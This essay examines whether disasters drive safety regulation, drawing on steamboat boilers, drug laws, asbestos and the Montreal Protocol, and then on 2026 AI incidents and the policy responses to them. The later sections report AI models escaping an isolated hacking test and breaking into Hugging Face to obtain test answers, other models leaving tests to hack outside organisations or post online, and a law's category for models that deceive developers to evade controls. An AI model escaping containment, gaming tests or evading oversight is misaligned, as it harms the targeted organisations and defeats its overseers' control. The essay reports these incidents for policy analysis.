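Lobbying can also influence which threats a government prepares for. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the US Strategic National Stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million went to anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. Emergent lobbied for those purchases, while nobody had a comparable reason to lobby for masks.

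### Did readiness rankings predict who did well?

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first, Britain second, South Korea 9th, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. In the first year of COVID-19, the United States and Britain did much worse than the other three, and the United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths from the disease.

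The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators reported in 2022 that readiness scores didn't predict infection or fatality rates across 177 countries. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections. But poor countries can look more successful because they often missed COVID-19 deaths and have younger populations. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues accounted for both and found that better-prepared countries did have lower death rates, although the United States remained an exception. Some of these researchers had worked on the index that produced the readiness scores, so an independent check would be useful.

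The later result seems more reliable because it uses estimates of excess deaths rather than official counts. Readiness probably helped, but the index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories and plans, and couldn't measure whether leaders would use them. Experience may have mattered here too, as the SARS study suggested.

### Has COVID-19 changed pandemic funding?

A rough calculation suggests that governments should spend a lot more on preparedness. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. The International Monetary Fund put the lost output from COVID-19 at about $13.8 trillion through 2024. The expected loss is therefore

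0.02 × $13.8 trillion ≈ $276 billion a year

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost the world about $31 billion a year. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss from pandemics by 11%, even without counting the deaths it prevented.

Funding for pandemic preparedness since COVID-19 has fallen well short of what was sought. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international aid, but a new Pandemic Fund raised only about $2 billion in its first two years. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, and Congress didn't provide it. In 2025 the Trump administration began to withdraw from the WHO, tried to cancel about $11 billion in health grants, many of them left over from the pandemic, and ended nearly $500 million of work on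 mRNA vaccines. WHO members did adopt a pandemic agreement that year, but they postponed the difficult rules on sharing viruses and vaccines.

Even the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, doesn't seem to have produced lasting investment in preparedness. Some of the cuts to that investment reflect anger about lockdowns and vaccine mandates, so a badly handled disaster can make people less willing to prepare for the next one.

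### Lobbying and expertise in AI policy

Companies have organised quickly to influence AI policy. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

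The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These figures also measure only how hard companies are trying to influence policy, since nobody knows which laws would have passed without the money.

AI regulators have far fewer resources than AI companies. In 2024 Congress gave the new US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) about $10 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff for fewer than 100 power reactors. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $195,000 a year, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. According to Stanford's AI Index, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work for a government in 2021. Britain has shown that this can change by starting its institute with £100 million and hiring senior researchers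 from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) points out that the public learned of the July attack only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. She says no existing policy on frontier AI would have required the companies to tell even the government. California's SB 53 requires some incident reports, but it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, which may be why she thinks it didn't apply.

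Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests running the usual release tests every few months on the best model inside each company. This would cover models that companies use internally before release. It would cost little and give officials better information, but they would still need enough experts to understand the results.

### Do slow institutions prevent bad laws?

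There are respectable arguments for making laws slowly. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a presidential veto might block a few good laws but would do more good by blocking bad ones. Laws are also hard to repeal once companies and officials have adapted to them, so a hasty mistake can last for decades. Such mistakes are a reasonable worry with AI, because few legislators understand it well and the technology changes quickly.

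The American response to swine flu in 1976 shows what can go wrong when a government acts quickly. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine.

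Slow lawmaking blocks bad laws, but it also keeps old ones in force and delays good ones. Delay matters most when the harm is permanent. Hamilton's argument is therefore stronger against a detailed licensing system for AI than against a requirement to report accidents, which Congress could easily repeal.

Ford's officials could also have produced and stored the vaccine, then waited to see whether the virus spread beyond Fort Dix before deciding whether to give it to everyone. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticised the officials for making both decisions at once.

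## Does safety regulation come only after disasters?

Many well-known safety laws followed a disaster or a scandal. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, describe a standard story in which a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians pass a law. The story fits several important laws fairly well, but it leaves out how long people had already been asking for them and doesn't explain why many disasters change nothing.

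### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* how it fits into his theory of how laws get made. People compete to have their problems noticed, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. These activities mostly go on separately, but a new law becomes possible when a problem, a proposal and political support briefly come together. Kingdon called this a policy window.

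A disaster can bring attention to a problem within hours, but writing a workable bill may take years, and public interest usually fades as people learn what the solution would cost. A disaster therefore helps most when somebody has already written a proposal and has allies in the legislature. Otherwise, politicians may pass a hasty law or just give more money to existing programmes.

Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to study in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a possible future harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and officials must learn of the event at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will matter. Slow harms, such as gradual poisoning, don't meet this definition. Politicians tend to learn of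 them through statistics that get worse over the years.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a good example of a focusing event. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years, according to Birkland, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Three Mile Island had less effect on legislation because Congress was already so divided over nuclear power, although the nuclear regulator issued many new requirements. School shootings in the United States also attract huge attention but seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when people disagree strongly about an issue, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland also found that after a disaster, interest groups often try to contain an issue as well as expand it (*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, 1998).

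### Steamboat boilers

The first American safety regulation concerned steamboats, whose boilers sometimes exploded. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended safety measures, but the state legislature ignored them, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. These laws did little because each covered only travel within its own state.

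*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces the federal government's response to boiler explosions. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill to consider banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832, but the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the problem. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen.

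The Senate had already passed a safety bill when the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The House then passed it too, and it became law that summer. The law was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and the law didn't specify what they should check. Boat owners paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income, so strict inspectors had little to gain. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent.

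Congress passed a much stronger law on 30 August 1852. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, this was 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another steamboat on the Hudson. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water every year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The government paid for the inspections, which western boat owners had wanted.

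Langlois and colleagues estimate how often boilers exploded on the western rivers and how far people travelled there. Their yearly figures imply the following totals, where a person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 90 | about 940 | 25 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | about 1,560 | 9 | 92 |
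| 1853–1860 | 47 | about 580 | 2.3 | 28 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s as mechanics improved the boilers, which helps explain why both laws look successful in this table. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues find no effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. Their rates imply that there would have been about 130 explosions after 1852 if the old pattern had continued, compared with the actual 47. If the additional explosions had been as deadly as those that happened, about 1,000 more people would have died.

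Some of that improvement probably had other causes. Just before 1852, many boats adopted a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. In 1849, the government had also printed 10,000 copies of a report explaining the Franklin Institute's findings. The study checked for this by treating 1848 or 1850 as the year of the change, and found no clear effect in either year.

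The finding that the 1838 law did nothing is less certain. The rate of explosions fell by more than half between 1838 and 1839 and never returned to its old level. The law may have helped a little, or captains may have been more careful after the *Moselle*.

The 1838 disaster led Congress to pass a pending bill, but the law was poor and wasn't replaced until 1852. If a law as good as the 1852 one had passed in 1838 and reduced deaths by the same proportion, it would have saved roughly 1,000 people in those 14 years. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the safety equipment wasn't available yet.

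Steamboats were also less dangerous than their reputation suggests. Between 1839 and 1852, boiler explosions killed people at about the same rate per mile as American cars did in the 1940s. The comparison is rough, because the car figures count vehicle-miles and the steamboat figures leave out other kinds of accident. Most fatal car crashes killed one or two people, and Congress didn't pass a comprehensive car safety law until 1966.

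### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required medicines to be labeled honestly but didn't require anyone to test their safety. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the act. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, describes the next five years as a campaign of attrition. He had helped write the bill and admits he was biased.

Makers of patent medicines fought the government's power to seize the same product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Newspapers, which earned a lot from medicine advertisements, mostly ignored the bill. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted by the autumn.

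In the summer of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug for infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for safety, and began shipping it in September. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other officials recovered over 97% of the 240 gallons produced. They could legally seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. Selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

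President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. Cavers thought some law would almost certainly have passed anyway, so the disaster probably affected the law's timing and contents more than whether it passed. The disaster's most important effect was a new section that required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The 1933 bill had no such requirement. Its drafters had kept to the existing system of acting against bad products after they went on sale, and Cavers thought Congress would not have accepted a broad licensing system. According to the FDA, the public outcry reshaped the drug rules and pushed the whole bill through Congress.

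The disaster didn't get reformers everything they wanted. In January 1938, three months after the deaths, the House debated who should regulate advertisements for food and medicines. Reformers wanted the FDA to do it, but the House left the job to the Federal Trade Commission and rejected an amendment to fine companies for false advertising. The elixir had killed people because nobody tested it, so the deaths were a much better argument for testing than for controls on advertising.

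Other drugs had been harming people for years. The head of the FDA pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, sold for weight loss, had caused deaths and blindness and was still doing so. Those cases came one at a time and got much less attention.

### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often missing parts of their arms and legs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors there and in Australia linked it to the defects.

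The United States mostly escaped the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, doubted the safety evidence and refused to approve the drug for sale. The 1938 law let her do this, so the response to one disaster greatly limited the harm from the next. But the manufacturer had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for experimental use, and at least 17 American babies were affected.

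Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. He introduced a bill in 1961, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it considerably. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Congress then restored some safeguards and added others, and President Kennedy signed the law in October.

The new law was less suited to the disaster that prompted it than the 1938 law had been. It required companies to prove that a drug worked, a change that economists later blamed for a fall in the number of new drugs. But thalidomide worked as a sedative; it was unsafe, and the existing law already let the FDA reject unsafe drugs. The new controls on experimental drugs were more relevant, because thalidomide had reached American patients as an experimental drug.

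Congress largely passed what reformers had already prepared, and a frightening story about safety helped them win stricter standards of evidence in general. But the law still left out measures to lower prices, which had been Kefauver's original aim. His experience fits Kingdon's theory well and shows that a disaster can lead to a law that addresses a somewhat different problem.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

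Some of the worst technological harms never involved a single disaster that forced governments to act. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects many such cases, of which asbestos is probably the clearest.

- In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers.
- In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory.
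- In 1930 a British government study found lung disease in most of the long-serving workers it examined. Rules to control dust in asbestos factories followed in 1931, but they did not protect builders and others who used the material.
- In 1955 Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer.
- In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer, including in people who had only lived near the mines.
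- Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's warning.

The agency's report estimated that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in Western Europe over the following 35 years, mostly because of past exposure. The United States took even longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the EPA did not ban the last type still imported until 2024.

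Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, which hides the scale of the problem while use of the material is still growing. Suppose its use doubles every ten years and it kills people 30 years after exposure. Today's deaths would then come from a time when use was an eighth as large. Even with an immediate ban, yearly deaths would rise eightfold over the next 30 years.

Asbestos victims were spread across many workplaces, and no single week had enough deaths to make the news. Many of the victims smoked, so companies could blame cigarettes for individual cases of lung cancer. Asbestos was also cheap and prevented fires, whose victims were much easier to see.

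The deaths of five New Jersey refinery workers in 1924 were a focusing event for leaded petrol, but they drew attention to the wrong group of people. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months and saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926.

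The workers had breathed in large amounts of concentrated additive, which the industry could prevent by handling it more carefully. The greater danger to the public was slow damage from small amounts of lead, which a study lasting a few months could hardly have detected. Once the factories were safer, the problem seemed solved, and the phase-out didn't begin for another half century.

The agency's collection doesn't prove that governments should heed every early warning, because it mostly covers warnings that turned out to be right. To address this objection, a second volume in 2013 examined 88 alleged false alarms. It found only four in which a government had clearly regulated a danger that didn't exist, one of them the swine flu programme of 1976. This is useful evidence that false alarms are not very common, but many of the other cases were still scientifically uncertain, and the count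 leaves out warnings that governments ignored and everybody forgot.

### Early laws that misfired

Governments can also regulate early but badly. Lindsey compares several old laws with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Lindsey thinks the bill repeated the mistake of the 1838 steamboat law by leaving important details for officials to fill in later. In his account, the Steamboat Inspection Service succeeded after Congress gave it clear standards in 1852 and central control in 1871. He also thinks the bill focused too much on how developers built a model and too little on how people would use it. Steamboat inspectors tested boilers, but eventually they also licensed crews and limited passenger numbers.

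His other main example suggests the opposite danger. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required somebody to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, some of which had already been in fatal accidents. The same rules later applied to much lighter cars, until Parliament raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour in 1896.

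Some writers blame the Red Flag Act for Britain's slow start in making cars. This is plausible only for the law's last ten years, because the first practical petrol cars appeared in the mid-1880s. Parliament had also relaxed the flag requirement in 1878. The Act more convincingly shows that detailed rules can stay in force for years after they become outdated, especially when established industries like them. Railway companies and carriage makers had supported strict limits on their new competitors.

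Lindsey recommends rules that are both specific and adaptable, but these aims conflict. The 1838 law was too vague to be useful, and the 1865 law was so specific that it soon made no sense. The 1852 steamboat law partly resolved this conflict by specifying exactly how to test a boiler while letting inspectors order other changes when they saw a problem.

SB 1047's threshold shows how quickly numbers can go out of date in AI. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of training such a model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below $100 million in about 16 months, after which a model could have exceeded the compute threshold without being covered by the law. But the law would still have covered the most expensive models,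 so this problem mattered more for companies following the leaders than for the leaders.

### Did anyone act before the harm?

In three famous cases, scientists or governments restrained a technology before it had caused a recognised disaster. They didn't all act equally early.

The first example is the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, in California. Scientists had just learned to combine genes from different species, and some worried that an altered bacterium might spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February and agreed to let most of the work continue with safeguards that depended on its estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes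 of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The rules for recombinant DNA research came before anyone had been hurt. Regulation was unusually easy in this case because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and companies had no products to lose. The pause on the experiments lasted only months. Scientists wrote the rules themselves, which probably increased compliance but also let them leave out questions such as biological weapons. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. As experiments continued without harm, the NIH relaxed its rules considerably. The early fears seem to have been exaggerated, but finding that out was worth a short delay.

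Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, in a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered evidence and campaigned for a ban. American and Chinese companies were already developing portable lasers that could damage eyes. The United States cancelled one of these weapons shortly before governments adopted the protocol.

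The ban on blinding laser weapons was mostly anticipatory, since it came before any army had used them widely. But people could easily imagine what blindness would mean for soldiers, and many remembered the men blinded by gas in the First World War. Armies also gave up very little, because the protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and allows those that guide missiles, measure distances or temporarily dazzle people. It has no system of inspections. There has been no widespread blinding since then, which may be because the ban works or because armies didn't find these weapons very useful.

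The Montreal Protocol is the most important of the three, because the chemicals it restricted were valuable and widely used. Companies put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Countries signed a general convention in March 1985 but didn't agree to cut production.

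Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 countries agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Strong evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss came out around the time of the agreement and just after it. Later amendments required rich countries to stop production by 1996 and gave poorer ones more time and money.

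The treaty was only partly anticipatory. Nobody could identify anyone killed by ozone loss, and negotiators deliberately avoided relying on the Antarctic findings while their cause was uncertain. But news of the "ozone hole" was sudden, easy to show on a map and alarming to the public, so it worked much like a focusing event. Diplomats had spent years preparing an agreement and were ready to make use of the news.

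The Montreal Protocol seems to have led companies to develop most of the substitutes for CFCs, although people often say the treaty succeeded because companies already had them. The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles that mentioned CFC substitutes with those that mentioned similar chemicals. Work on the substitutes rose sharply relative to the comparison group after the treaty was signed in 1987. Chemists had known about some of the molecules for years, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had studied substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped when new rules seemed unlikely. The comparison chemicals may not show exactly what would have happened without a treaty, but the timing makes Dugoua's explanation convincing.

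The treaty also looked like a good deal for the United States. In 2007 Cass Sunstein reported US government estimates that it would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These totals depend heavily on how economists value lives many decades ahead, but even a tenth of the smaller figure would have exceeded the cost, so the American government had good reason to act whatever other countries did.

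### What the early cases had in common

The table compares these cases. Its dates are approximate because people can disagree about what counts as the first clear warning or the first strong rule.

| Case | Warning to strong rule | Visibility of harm | Producers | Substitutes | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1817–1852 | Sudden explosions | Many boat owners | Better boilers and pumps | Moderate |
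| Untested medicines | 1933–1938 | Deaths within weeks | Many drug companies | Tested medicines | Low at first |
| Medicines after thalidomide | 1959–1962 | Defects visible at birth | Many drug companies | Tested medicines | High, because of long trials |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898–1999 | Disease decades later | Many manufacturers and builders | Poor at first, good later | High |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925–1985 | Slow damage, hard to detect | Few additive makers, many refiners | Other ways to improve petrol | Moderate |
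| Recombinant DNA | 1973–1976 | None observed | Few laboratories | Weakened bacteria | Low |
| Blinding lasers | 1986–1995 | Few known injuries, easy to imagine | Few armed forces | Other weapons | Low |
| CFCs | 1974–1987 | Ozone loss visible on maps | About 20 companies | Mostly developed after the treaty | Lower than feared |

Governments or scientists acted early when few organisations had to change and the cost was low or fell quickly. Substitutes helped, but they didn't have to exist in advance, as the CFC case shows. Visible harm could speed up a law even when many companies opposed it. Asbestos lacked almost all of these advantages and took by far the longest to regulate.

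Eight cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially since several of them usually occur together. Costs are also hard to judge at the time. Makers of CFCs expected replacing them to be much more expensive than it was, while the people who planned the 1962 drug law may have underestimated its costs.

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but far more money is at stake. Customers have no obvious substitute for more capable AI, though they may be able to use narrower or better-controlled systems for many tasks. A large cyberattack would be easy to see, but a gradual loss of human control might resemble the harm from leaded petrol, with small changes that people dispute for years. An early accident could also lead companies to fix a narrow fault while the larger danger remained.

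### The disasters that people forget

Lists of famous disasters make disasters seem much more likely to lead to laws than they are. Suppose 20 out of 100 disasters each lead to a new safety law, and governments pass 5 more safety laws without a disaster. Someone who studied only the laws would find that 80% of them followed a disaster, but would miss the 80 disasters that led to no law.

For example, estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852, and Congress passed two safety laws in that time. The number of deaths did not determine how fast Congress reacted. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people or more, the worst maritime disaster in American history. Newspapers were occupied with other news, as President Lincoln had been assassinated less than two weeks earlier.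 Congress didn't put steamboat inspectors under a central authority until 1871.

A disaster in one country may also do little to protect people in another. In 2022 about 70 children died in The Gambia after taking cough syrup that investigators found to contain diethylene glycol and a similar poison. Americans had learned from Elixir Sulfanilamide 85 years earlier how deadly diethylene glycol was in medicine. Regulators everywhere knew about the danger, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could test imported medicines.

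The lists also leave out successes. Agencies write many safety rules each year after looking at accident statistics or new research, and few people hear about them. A fair test would take every serious accident of a certain kind and every relevant rule, and check which are connected. Birkland came closer by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as groups. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event usually isn't enough, and governments tend to act after several similar ones, including some in neighbouring places.

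## Do AI incidents lead to regulation?

Disasters have often helped safety laws pass, so some AI researchers expected governments to act on AI after an alarming but limited accident, which they call a warning shot. One occurred in July 2026, and the five months since are a short test of that expectation.

### The July attack and the warnings before it

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI admitted the system was its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, one of them stronger than anything it had released. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards and tried to keep them in an isolated system. The models got out and attacked Hugging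 Face to get the test answers, apparently without anyone telling them to. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was small.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had left a test and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August.

Toner is probably right that no AI law required anyone to disclose the July attack. Laws in California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the July attack arguably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, these laws would have required OpenAI to tell state officials, not the public.

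The August essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several earlier incidents that might have had the same effect:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful attacks.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
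- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got onto the open internet during a test and posted on public web pages without instructions.

Congress responded to the first with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Policymakers gave the other two very little attention. Looking only at the July attack would exaggerate how often incidents lead to action, just as looking only at famous disasters would.

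The essay suggests that people noticed the July attack partly because the companies stressed its importance, whereas Anthropic mentioned the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also publicised the Chinese attacks, which made front pages and were soon forgotten. The number of incidents may matter more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, said in Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that the July attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now received several warnings within months. That fits research suggesting that governments tend to act after several similar events.

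### What happened after July

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Under way before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Probably |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes |
| 28 July | Employees' letter on pacing | Statement | Unclear |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | Official inquiry | No |
| September | California's AI bills | Binding if signed | Mostly |
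| September | Bill to ban superintelligence | Bill | The idea was |
| September | OpenAI's training pause | Voluntary | No |
| September | US-China incident channel | Agreement between governments | Partly |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary | Partly |
| 30 November | OpenAI essay on limits to superintelligence | Statement | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary | No |

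The two fastest bills came too soon after the attack for it to have inspired most of their contents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill together. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The act would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and continually assess safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

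Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require large developers to report incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026). A bill like this takes more than a day to write, so the sponsors presumably had much of it ready, as people who use a policy window usually do.

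The attack may have had more influence on the bill to ban superintelligence. In July, Greg Casar responded to it by calling for mandatory testing and disclosure, and for international cooperation. By September, after several more disclosures, he and Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency existed. However, campaigners had called for a ban before July, and Casar already supported regulation.

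Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably have the first two, so the ban could apply to them, depending on how many of these abilities a model must have.

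SB 53 was already in force in California. The state's legislators must introduce most bills by February, so the AI bills that reached the governor in September were probably introduced before the attack, though legislators could still amend them in August.

### The White House had already started to change

In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass. Kahn and Forlini write that the administration's approach changed in April, when the hacking abilities of Mythos alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In June President Trump invited companies to let the government test models 30 days before release, but ruled out mandatory licensing.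 The same month, his administration made Anthropic suspend its newest models.

By mid-July, before anyone knew that OpenAI was behind the attack, the White House was also reviewing a proposal for an industry body to set AI standards. The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves. The September Accord, signed by Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, took a similar approach. It relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. The attack may have made the companies keener to sign, but the administration preferred self-regulation both before and after it.

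It is harder to tell whether the attack led to the incident channel with China. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, and the two presidents had a summit planned for September anyway. The attack did give them an obvious example of what to report to each other. Sharing news of accidents doesn't limit either country's AI development, but it could make later limits easier to agree on.

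### What companies gave up

The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI's admission. Its organisers may have started before the admission, since they had to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 signatures. OpenAI's leaders took up the subject in September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's appeal on 9 September. Two days later, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other developers. Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing.

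TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected on 16 September that no company had named a future model that would arrive later as a result. The objection was fair at the time, but later that month OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models to work on security. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman also said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack. These are the company responses most clearly connected to the incidents.

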